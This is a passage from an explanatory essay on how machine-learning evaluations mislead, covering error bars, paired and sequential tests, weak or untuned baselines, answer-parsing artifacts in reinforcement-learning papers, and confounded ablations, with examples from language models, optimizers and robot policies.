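The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these almost disappeared in the re-test. II-Thought and FastCuRL did better on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found that much less of the gain carried over to the newer AIME 2025 questions. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly, though its gain also shrank. Its developers, Luo, Tan and colleagues, had reported 43.1% against 28.8% on AIME 2024, a lead of 14.3 points. In the re-test,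 the lead was 8.3 points.

Several other kinds of gain held up. Reinforcement learning clearly helped base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason. For example, Oat-Zero raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math from 64.3% to 79.4% on the 500-question test, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero, also trained from a base model, beat the developer's own instruction-trained version on five of the six tests. Training directly on worked solutions from larger models gave the most dependable gains. OpenThinker's score rose from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025.

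Hochlehnert and colleagues were a little too harsh. Their opening figure shows that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of scores the original model gets from run to run. But the improved scores are averages of ten runs, and an average varies much less than a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6 points is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference (explained below), which would be significant if it were the only comparison. After correcting for the nine such models tested, STILL-3's lead is no longer significant, but DeepScaleR's leads on both AIME tests remain significant.

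### How those conclusions have aged

The warning about small tests has held up, but the more pessimistic conclusion, that the field still lacked a reliable and scalable way to do this kind of reinforcement learning, was out of date within months.

In October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* presented a recipe based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Its researchers used early results to predict the performance of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and the prediction was close. Two months later, in *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised its AIME 2024 score from 28% to 58% with a simple recipe and a long training run of 4,000 steps.

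In practice, two or three seeds would leave little doubt about a 30-point gain. With an *s* of 5 points, the formula gives a required number below one. Hochlehnert and colleagues correctly found that most methods from early 2025 added little to this model, but their finding covered only those methods and training runs, and reinforcement learning could improve the model much more.

Evaluation habits have also improved. Researchers now often have the model answer each AIME question 32 times and average the results, as in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026). Averaging removes most of the random variation between the model's answers to the same question, but the score still depends on only 30 questions.

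### What an error bar has to cover

A score can change because the researchers trained with a different seed, because they tested on different questions or arrangements of objects, or because the model or robot behaved differently on the same test. An error bar usually covers only some of this variation, and authors don't always say which part.

The distilled model's AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs, and averaging 32 runs would cut that to about 0.8. Suppose the 30 questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. With an average score of 28.7%, a single answer then has a variance of 0.287 × 0.713, or about 0.205. Randomness in the model's answers accounts for about a third of that, and differences in difficulty between questions account for the rest. Over 30 questions, those differences give a standard error of about 6.7 points, which more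 runs on the same questions can't reduce. An error bar of less than a point is therefore correct for these 30 questions but far too small for a claim about competition mathematics in general.

Robot evaluations have a similar problem when they test only one trained policy. Suppose a policy succeeds in 75% of 500 trials. The standard error from chance in the trials is only 1.9 points. But if policies trained with different seeds have true success rates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for the method's average success rate is about 5.4 points. Testing five policies for 100 trials each would reduce it to about 3 points with the same total number of trials, but would require four more training runs.

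Statisticians use the term *pseudoreplication* for counting observations from the same run as independent. Krishnamachari gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a tiny error, as if there had been a million experiments. The remedy is to compute one number for each independent run and then calculate the error from those numbers.

"Independent" runs can still share part of their training. *WinDOM* (2026) trains a model to find buttons and other elements on a computer screen. The seed controls which 8,000 examples the model trains on, their order, and the random choices during training, but all three runs start from the same partly trained checkpoint. Their scores differ by less than 1 point on each test set, which doesn't include any variation from the earlier stage of training.

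The symbol ± is ambiguous too. The *standard deviation* describes how much individual runs differ, and it does not shrink as researchers add runs. The *standard error*, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, describes how precisely they know the average. If five seeds average 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers could correctly report 75 ± 5 (standard deviation), 75 ± 2.2 (standard error) or 75 ± 6.2 (95% confidence interval). A reader who mistakes the standard error for a confidence interval will think the result is almost three times as precise as it is.

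Error bars don't account for changes in the evaluation procedure. Verma's best search agent, a language model that looks up answers, scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from a trivia set and 55.6% on a later test with 500. The first score had a margin of error of about 16 points, so sampling error could explain the drop. But the same agent averaged about 31% and 23% in two 500-question evaluations, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Verma has not found the cause.

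Reinforcement-learning researchers had already faced much of this problem. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues urged them to report intervals instead of single averages, and Rawat (2026) covers that work in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With eight scores of 20, 71, 73, 74, 76, 77, 79 and 98, the ordinary mean is 71 and the interquartile mean is 75. A single outlier has little effect on the interquartile mean, which also uses more of the data than the median does. But it leaves out the run that scored 20, and that run matters to a buyer if one training run in eight produces a robot that drops most of the cups.

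### Paired tests and multiple comparisons

Researchers can often detect smaller differences with the same number of trials by testing both policies under the same conditions. Suppose they try a new policy and a baseline on the same 100 arrangements of cups. Both succeed on 62 arrangements and both fail on 22. Only the new policy succeeds on 13, and only the baseline succeeds on 3, so their success rates are 75% and 65%. Fisher's exact test ignores the pairing and gives a p-value above 0.1. A *paired test* uses only the 16 arrangements on which the policies differed. If the policies were equally good, each of those 16 successes would be equally likely to come from either policy, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2% of the time.

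Pairing works because hard arrangements are hard for both policies, so that source of variation cancels. The same is true when language models answer the same questions. Krishnamachari recommends a similar approach, called *blocking*, for conditions that drift over time. If researchers run the baseline in the morning and the new method in the afternoon, a change in lighting or motor temperature may look like an improvement. They should interleave the two in random order.

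The more comparisons a paper makes, the more likely at least one will look significant by chance. If a new method has no real advantage on any of 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one result with a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 results would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

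Testing on several benchmarks can also strengthen a claim. If two methods were equally good, one of them would lead on at least nine out of ten benchmarks only about 2% of the time, so such a result is evidence of a difference even if none of the ten leads is significant on its own. This holds only if the researchers chose the benchmarks in advance and the results are independent. If one lucky training run produced all ten scores, they are much closer to a single observation.

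Ranking seven policies involves 21 pairwise comparisons, and ranking twenty involves 190. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed data from RoboArena, a public leaderboard for robot policies that collects evaluations from several laboratories. With 5,106 evaluations of seven policies, the leaderboard's own method puts all seven in order. *AnyRank* allowed a 10% chance of any error in the ranking and could not separate any of the top five, whose average progress scores ran from 0.40 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the last two places were clear. The leaderboard's method had also ordered the top five differently when it had about half as much data.

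### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

The main objection to running this many trials is the time it takes. A person has to put the cups back by hand after every trial, so 356 trials for each of two policies could take weeks. Many teams instead run a few trials, look at the results, and decide whether to do more.

Repeating an ordinary significance test as trials come in produces more false positives, because each test is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05 by chance. If researchers test after every tenth of the planned trials and stop as soon as the result is significant, they will find a difference between two equally good policies about 19% of the time, instead of 5%.

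*Sequential tests* allow for repeated looks. The method that Snyder and colleagues published in 2026 works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1. After each pair of trials, one per policy, it multiplies the stake by

1 + *b* × (new policy's score − baseline's score)

where *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that the software sets before seeing the result. Suppose *b* is always 0.5. If only the new policy succeeds, the stake grows by half. If only the baseline succeeds, the stake halves, and if both succeed or both fail it doesn't change. When the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So researchers can check after every pair, stop once the stake reaches 20, and conclude that the new policy is better with at most a 5% risk of a false positive. With this fixed bet, eight wins for the new policy and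 no losses would be enough.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that needs a maximum number of trials set in advance and makes better use of the permitted risk. It required up to 32% fewer trials than previous sequential tests. In one robot towel-folding experiment, two checkpoints from the same training run succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. The method would have settled that comparison after 19 to 23 trials per checkpoint.

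For the 2026 paper, the researchers replayed existing data from ten comparisons between two robot policies, five in simulation and five on physical robots. They measured the savings compared with running every planned trial.

| Scoring | Simulation (2,000 planned trials) | Physical robots (500 planned trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 25–35% fewer | 16–25% fewer |
| Partial credit for completed steps | about 70% fewer | about 45% fewer |

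Partial credit helps because a failed trial still provides some information. With success-or-failure scoring, three of the five physical comparisons were still undecided after all 50 trials per policy, and with partial credit only one was. But a policy can complete more steps on average and still finish the task less often, so researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see the results.

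For more than two policies, the ranking method of Badithela and colleagues gives extra trials to the pairs that are hard to separate. Once it has settled an easy pair, it also transfers that pair's share of the permitted risk to the other pairs. It needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than a sequential test with a Bonferroni correction.

These methods assume independent trials under the same conditions. An evaluator who knows which policy is running can violate this assumption by placing the cups more carefully for one of them. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the gap between policies, because the test stops when the results look unusually good. Researchers who want to know how much better a policy is, not just whether it is better, should complete the planned trials.

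Sequential tests also save few trials when two policies have similar success rates. In 2025 Snyder and colleagues compared two public vision-language-action models, Octo and OpenVLA, at putting a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68% of its 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76% of its 100. None of the sequential tests reached a decision, and if those percentages were the true success rates, the researchers would have needed to allow for about 500 trials per model. They reported the comparison as undecided and noted that OpenVLA might still be the better model.

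## Weak, untuned or outdated baselines

Even a thousand trials per policy can only show that a new method beats the baseline the researchers ran. If that baseline was weak, more trials will give a more precise estimate of the gap, but the gap will still be inflated.

### Unequal tuning

A method's *tuning budget* is the number of hyperparameter settings researchers try before choosing one. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's true success rate varies across settings with a standard deviation of 4 points. By the formula for the best of *N* runs, the best of 50 settings should be about 9 points above the average setting, and the best of two only about 2 points above it. Researchers who try 50 settings of their own method and two of the baseline should therefore find a gap of nearly 7 points.

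A separate test set removes the luck involved in picking the best of many scores, but it doesn't remove the gap from unequal tuning. The better-tuned policy really does outperform the other, but only because the researchers spent more effort on its settings.

Research on *optimizers*, the rules that decide how each batch of training data changes a model's parameters, is a well-measured example. Most developers of large language models use an optimizer called AdamW. A faster one would save a lot of money in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and many papers have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. A speedup of 2 means AdamW needs twice as much text as the new optimizer to reach the same *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

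In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. When they changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore have shown a twofold speedup over that baseline without being any better than AdamW with a better learning rate.

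For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer with the same search, or *sweep*. They listed candidate values for each hyperparameter, which for AdamW included the learning rate, the batch size and the number of warm-up steps. They then changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the list until no single change helped. In one of AdamW's sweeps, doubling the warm-up cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size cut it further to 3.263.

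They ran full sweeps for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. For six larger combinations, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best settings from the earlier results. To check the predictions, they ran one full sweep for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

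Giving every optimizer the same settings is simpler but unfair, because different optimizers work best at different settings. *Weight decay*, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. The optimizer Soap lost its advantage over Mars, a weaker optimizer, when Soap's learning rate was set to twice its best value.

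After fair hyperparameter sweeps, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best speedup was about 1.1 times. The extra speed no longer produced better scores on ten downstream tests, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and the new optimizer Muon averaged 67.0%. Optimizers such as Muon also need more computation per step. Earlier work had reduced that overhead to under 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1 times speedup.

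Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and Wen and colleagues found that Soap's claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to the true figure. The developers of Sophia, another optimizer, had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters.

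The ranking of optimizers could also change during a single run. Researchers usually raise the learning rate quickly at the start of training and later lower it towards zero. While the rate is high, the updates are too coarse for the model to settle, and much of the improvement comes as the rate falls. Some optimizers gain more from this final phase than others, so Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross, sometimes more than once. Changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster early on but level off too soon. Researchers who compare two optimizers halfway through may therefore pick the one that would have done worse by the end. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

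A fair sweep gives a fair ranking only for the conditions it covers. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon ahead of Mars, but a benchmark that Semenov and colleagues ran at about the same time put Mars ahead. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that Semenov's group did most of its tuning with much smaller batches, which favour optimizers that average out noise. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that papers differ in model size, batch size, hardware and tuning effort, so readers often can't tell a better optimizer from a better-tuned baseline.

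### Starting models that score too low

Papers about further training often use the starting model as the baseline and report its score before and after training. If the evaluation fails to count some of the starting model's correct answers, teaching the model to give answers in a form the evaluation counts will look like an improvement in reasoning.

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared the score each paper reported for its starting models with the model developer's official figure or with the standardized re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated starting model.

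Chandak and colleagues point to several ordinary settings that can lower a score:

- **Prompt.** A model may solve more problems, or present its answers more clearly, with one set of instructions than with another. Worked examples in the prompt also help it follow the required format.
- **Answer parsing.** A program usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box. If the model writes "the answer is 12" in a sentence, the program may count it as wrong.
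- **Token limit.** If the software cuts off a long response before the final answer, the model gets no credit for correct working.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random the model's word choices are, and some models do worse when it differs from the developer's recommendation.

The best-known of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests rewards that should teach a model nothing. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training it with rewards for correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and training it with random rewards added 21.4.

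Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same starting model. From that baseline, correct rewards would add about 14 points and random rewards about 6.5. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, likewise notes that a corrected baseline accounts for only part of the gain. These figures may understate the gains, since a prompt that helps the starting model might also help the trained one.

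Shao and colleagues examined the problem in an appendix by testing the starting model with five prompts. The last column below shows accuracy divided by the share of readable answers, assuming unreadable answers were counted as wrong.

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Responses with a readable answer | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
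| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

With the default prompt, the program couldn't extract an answer from about a fifth of the responses. But accuracy varied widely even among the answers it could extract, so parsing failures probably explain only part of the difference. Shao and colleagues also doubted that format explained much of it.

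The placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" added 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that random text does not always help, and they singled out this example because it did so well.

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team said their results held across several prompts. Models trained with the first three prompts in the table did end up with similar scores, which supports the team's claim that training helped. But those models started anywhere from 49.4% to 63.2%, so the size of the gain must have depended heavily on the prompt. Chandak and colleagues were right that the reported gains were unreliable, although their comparison could not establish the correct gains.

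In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept the 21.4-point figure but warned that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect better reasoning. Researchers still disagree about what causes these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three explanations, including that the model had already seen the test problems.

Another of the seven papers deals with formatting more directly. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models for being confident, without checking whether their answers were correct. To see whether the models had merely learned the right format, they also trained versions that received a reward only for formatting. These are averages over their five tests:

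| Starting model | Before training | Format reward only | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 53.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% |

Formatting alone produced about two-thirds of the gain for the mathematics model and one-third for the general one. Prabhudesai and colleagues concluded that their method does more than teach formatting, and the remaining gains support this. However, they describe the mathematics models as starting at "zero or near zero", but their results table lists starting scores between 9% and 96%.

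In the same table, Mistral-7B started at 17.9% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%. A score well below chance is a warning sign that the model is probably losing credit for answers the program can't read. Training for format alone raised the score to 24.0%.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of parsing by scoring the same responses in two ways. Asked about a runner's average speed, one starting model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and after training it put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxes marked the first one wrong. On 500 science questions, training appeared to raise the score by 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but by 9.8 points when either form was accepted.

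Lyu repeated this with four pairs of starting and trained models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points when measured with programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with Lyu's more tolerant program. Changes in format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain, or 77% when independent language models read the responses instead.

The effect was close to zero on two sets of mathematics problems, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers, and almost absent for a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters. Lyu also chose which programs to use on which tests, so the 82% describes gains in Lyu's own test runs, not the gains that the models' developers published.

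Even in mathematics, scoring programs can differ in which answers they count as equivalent. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports that accepting equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for ½, raised one 8-billion-parameter starting model's score on MATH-500 by about 18 points.

### Stale numbers

Researchers often copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of running the baseline again. This saves time and can be fairer than a rushed rerun or reimplementation, which can understate what the baseline can do. But the copied score also understates it if other groups have since found better settings for the method.

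*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) estimated how often this happens in graph learning, which deals with networks such as atoms in a molecule or papers linked by citations. Ritzert followed citations from a few well-known papers and used language models to read the results tables. By mid-October 2026, the collection contained 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

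The software matched results by dataset, task and method name. It treated "GCN" (a simple and widely used graph network), "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as the same method. For each result, Ritzert checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for that method on that dataset. If both papers gave standard deviations, Ritzert used a standard significance test. If only one did, the difference counted as significant when the other paper's score fell outside that paper's 95% confidence interval. If neither did, any difference counted as significant.

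By this measure, 67.1% of papers contained at least one score significantly below an earlier published value for the same method, but only 16.8% of individual comparable results were significantly lower. The share of papers is higher because papers list many results. A paper with just six comparable results, each with an independent 16.8% chance of being too low, would have a 67% chance of containing at least one low score.

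Ritzert also measured how much of the gap between a baseline's listed score and the record for any method closes when a better published score for the baseline is used. For example, if a paper lists a baseline at 70%, another paper has reported 76% for it, and the record is 80%, the better score closes 60% of the gap. The better score closed at least half the gap in 38.5% of the cases Ritzert examined, and in 75% of cases on one group of datasets with long-range connections. Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues had shown in 2023 that low baseline scores on those datasets made newer transformer models look more impressive than they were. A simple GCN now holds the record on one of those datasets.

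Ritzert's procedure probably exaggerates the problem by comparing each score with the best published one, which may have come from a lucky run, and by not correcting for the number of comparisons. Matching methods by name can also combine different versions of a method, and different papers may have used different test procedures.

On the other hand, in a manual check of ten papers, the software had found only 63.9% of the results it should have, although 99.2% of those it extracted were correct. It must therefore have missed some better earlier scores. The 67.1% is best read as evidence that outdated or poorly tuned baselines are common, not as the share of papers with false conclusions.

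Low scores were rarer on a group of datasets with a public, manually maintained leaderboard. This may be because authors use better numbers when they can find them easily, though those datasets may also differ in other ways.

### Missing rivals

A paper can tune all its baselines properly and still omit the most important one. In graph learning, an obvious baseline is a plain neural network that ignores the connections between items. Ritzert found that in 57.3% of the papers that used a small dataset called Cornell, every graph method scored below the best published result for such a network. Some of those results were published after the papers, but the comparison suggests that Cornell is a poor test of whether a model makes good use of a graph.

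Machine learning for physics has a similar problem. Engineers normally simulate the flow of air or water by solving equations numerically on a grid, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers that claimed such a speedup and found that 60 had used a weak numerical baseline, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026).

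A numerical solver can easily be made a weak baseline because its speed depends on how accurate the answer has to be. For a two-dimensional flow, doubling the grid spacing and the time step cuts the work by a factor of eight. If a neural network is only as accurate as this coarser simulation, researchers who time it against the finer one can report an eightfold speedup that the solver could also achieve with the coarser settings. A fair comparison uses an efficient solver and tests both methods at the same accuracy or the same running time.

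AI agents now make it much easier to add a missing baseline. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 prediction tasks from studies that had proposed new deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task, without pretrained models or a GPU and with at most 30 minutes of running time. The agent made five independent attempts at each task and had no access to the correct test answers.

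They measured a baseline's strength on a scale between a trivial rule, such as always predicting the average, and the published method:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

If the trivial rule scores 50%, the baseline 88% and the published method 90%, the baseline achieves 38 of the published method's 40 points of improvement over the trivial rule, a strength of 95%. Ellington and colleagues found a median strength of 95.5%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published method.

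The other 24 published methods stayed ahead, six of them by more than half the distance from the trivial rule. A strength of 95% doesn't make the deep model worthless, because the last few percent can matter a great deal in a field such as medicine.

More than half of the working programs used boosted decision trees, a standard technique for tabular data, but 47 of 157 used a neural-network library, so not all of the baselines were simple. The agent could usually see the score it had to beat, and some of the papers or datasets may have been in its training data. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the deep models. Still, if an agent can match a published method in half an hour on an ordinary processor, the original study should probably have included a stronger baseline.

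Robotics researchers can also make a comparison easier by choosing a small, older policy as the baseline. Paxton's satirical guide to faking robotics results uses Octo, an open-source robot policy from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, as its example of a convenient baseline. AI Agent Index's *Octo* lists a release date of May 2024 and 93 million parameters for the larger version. That is very small for a recent robot policy. OpenVLA, released a month later, has about 7 billion parameters.

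Octo has legitimate uses as a baseline. A researcher who needs a small policy for cheap hardware may have good reason to choose it, and it was not clearly worse than OpenVLA in the carrot test that Snyder and colleagues ran. But a paper from late 2026 that beats only Octo hasn't shown that its method improves on current ones. (New methods may also have more data or computing power than the baseline, which is a separate problem.)

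### When a weaker baseline is defensible

Researchers most often excuse untuned baselines by citing limited computing power, and this is often a valid reason. If AdamW has eight hyperparameters with four candidate values each, trying every combination takes 65,536 runs. Changing one at a time, as Wen and colleagues did, takes about 25 runs per pass through the list. They also reduced the computation by doing most of their tuning on small models. A researcher who can do only ten runs per method can still make a reasonably fair comparison by giving every method ten runs and stating that limit in the paper.

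Tuning a baseline is harder on physical robots. Testing 20 settings for 50 trials each would take 1,000 trials before the final comparison starts. Researchers may have to choose settings in simulation or use the baseline's published ones. They should then be cautious about interpreting small performance gaps, particularly if they spent months tuning their own policy on the same robot.

Equal tuning budgets are not always fair, because an established method may have defaults that researchers have refined for years and may therefore need less tuning than a new one. Default settings are also a sensible choice if the question is how well a method works without tuning. But outperforming a baseline that uses default settings doesn't show that the new method is better when both are well tuned.

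If the baseline's code is unavailable, researchers can copy its published score, as long as they use the same test procedure. They can also reimplement the baseline, but they should report the original score beside the reimplementation's so that readers can compare the new method with both. Suppose the original paper reports 76% and the reimplementation gets 70%. A new method that gets 78% leads the published score by 2 points and the reimplementation by 8.

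Researchers can also overcorrect by tuning the baseline on the test set, which inflates its score and may hide a real improvement. In the earlier example of five equally good checkpoints, selection raised the measured success rate from a true 75% to about 80%, so a new method with a true rate of 78% would appear to lose. Insisting on the highest published score for every baseline can have the same effect, because some of those scores were lucky. Researchers should tune both methods on the validation set instead.

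### Signs of a weak baseline

The most useful check is to look up the baseline's score in its original paper and in two or three later ones. If a new paper reports 68% against 60% for the baseline, but other groups have repeatedly got 66% from that baseline on the same test, the lead is probably closer to 2 points than 8. A single higher score elsewhere is weaker evidence, because it may come from a lucky run or a different test procedure.

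Appendices often show how much tuning each method received. A long table of settings for the new method alongside "we used default hyperparameters for the baselines" suggests unequal effort. In papers about further training, readers can check whether the starting model had the same prompt, token limit and answer parser as the trained one. Even identical conditions can favour the trained model if it learned to suit them, so it helps to test both models with a second prompt or a more lenient parser. When authors publish the models' full responses, anyone can rescore them as Lyu did, without training anything.

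## Unequal conditions and gains credited to the wrong cause

Researchers can tune both methods carefully, run enough trials, measure the performance gap between them correctly, and still be wrong about what caused it. This happens when the new method also has more training data, a larger model, more attempts at each question, or a more helpful test setup than the baseline.

### Two changes at once

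Suppose a laboratory invents a new way to train the cup-shelving policy and records extra demonstrations during the same project. Its paper compares the finished policy, which succeeds 75% of the time, with the old one at 60%. Training all four combinations would have given these success rates:

| | Old data | New data | Gain from new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
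| New method | 62% | 75% | 13 points |
| Gain from new method | 2 points | 3 points | |

The paper reports a 15-point gain for its method, but the method adds only 2 or 3 points, depending on the data. Most of the rest comes from the extra demonstrations. Over the old policy, the method alone adds 2 points and the extra demonstrations alone add 12, for a total of 14. The remaining point is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present.

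The most useful missing result is the old method trained on the new data, because it differs from the finished policy only in the method. Training and testing this one extra policy gives a rough estimate of the method's effect, but a precise estimate takes many trials. By the formula given earlier for robot trials, distinguishing a 72% success rate from 75% takes about 3,400 trials per policy.

Sometimes a gain comes from repairing a fault in the starting model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the learned numbers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model repeated itself until it hit the length limit on 93% of the problems, and the edit cut that to 33%. But with its long "thinking" mode off, as it is by default, the unedited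 model already scores 44–52%. The same kind of edit on a Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. The edit to Qwen reduced the repetition, but the sixfold gain is poor evidence that it taught the model mathematics.

### Equal data and equal models

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together so that, for example, a photo of one bird retrieves others of the same species. Papers in this field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020), a well-known audit of these claims, pointed out that newer papers often used stronger image networks than the older results they compared themselves with. When old and new methods used the same network and tuning procedure, the improvements were marginal at best.

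*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* describes a similar case in language modelling, where Melis and colleagues found that a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better hyperparameter tuning. When the designs were compared on equal terms, a standard one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison of this kind. Some researchers build robot policies from vision-language models, while others start from image or video generators and also train the policy to generate future camera images. Comparing the success rates of the two approaches doesn't show which of these differences matters. The paper therefore keeps the policy architecture, data, optimizer and number of training updates fixed and changes only what the policy learns about the future. In its alternative,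 the policy predicts a compact description of the future image, produced by a second, frozen network, instead of the image itself.

Two existing policies, FastWAM and ImageWAM, were tested on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO that varies conditions such as camera angle and object position.

| What the policy learns, besides actions | FastWAM | ImageWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6% | 61.4% |
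| To generate future images | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| To predict descriptions of future images | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| To predict descriptions, using the best source tested | 64.5% | 80.0% |

Learning about the future clearly helped FastWAM, but replacing images with descriptions from its own pretrained network added only 0.3 points. The other 9 points came from switching to descriptions from a simpler image encoder. For ImageWAM, replacing the images added nearly 15 points by itself. More computation can't explain these gains, since the new training uses less computation per update once the descriptions have been stored.

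Yu and colleagues were testing their own method, so this isn't an independent audit, and the last row shows the best of five variants for each policy. They are careful about what they matched, though, and warn that a later comparison of policies built from several kinds of pretrained network can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the architectures also differ.

Papers also need to control for extra training. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added new components to π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, and trained them for 10,000 steps on LIBERO-Plus data. Success on one group of tasks rose from 90.97% to 93.88%. To check whether the extra training alone could explain the gain, the paper also trained the original model for another 10,000 steps, and its success rate fell to 88.38%.

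That is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation. But the control trained the model's usual parameters, while the new method froze the main ones and trained only the added parts, so the two differ in more than the new components. Chen and colleagues report two more seeds, which scored 92.80% and 92.13%. Averaged over all three seeds, the gain over the published model is about 2 points instead of 2.9.

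### What an ablation can miss

Five new components can be combined in 32 ways, so researchers rarely train a policy for every combination. The usual ablation starts from the full system and removes one component at a time, which requires training only five more policies. In the cup example, removing the new method lowers performance by 3 points and removing the new data lowers it by 13, which is close enough to their true effects.

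Removing one component at a time can also give badly misleading results. Suppose a wrist camera and a depth sensor both help the robot locate the cup. It succeeds 70% of the time with neither and 80% with either or both. Removing only one of them doesn't lower the success rate, because the other does the same job. Both would therefore look useless in the ablation table, although removing both lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points.

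The opposite happens when two components work only together. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time with both and 70% with only one or neither, removing either one lowers the success rate by 10 points. A reader who adds the two drops will credit the pair with 20 points, when the total gain is 10.

Yu and colleagues found a large interaction by running all four combinations of two choices. They started the policy's visual network either from pretrained values or from random ones, and did the same for the frozen network that supplies the descriptions. These are success rates on LIBERO:

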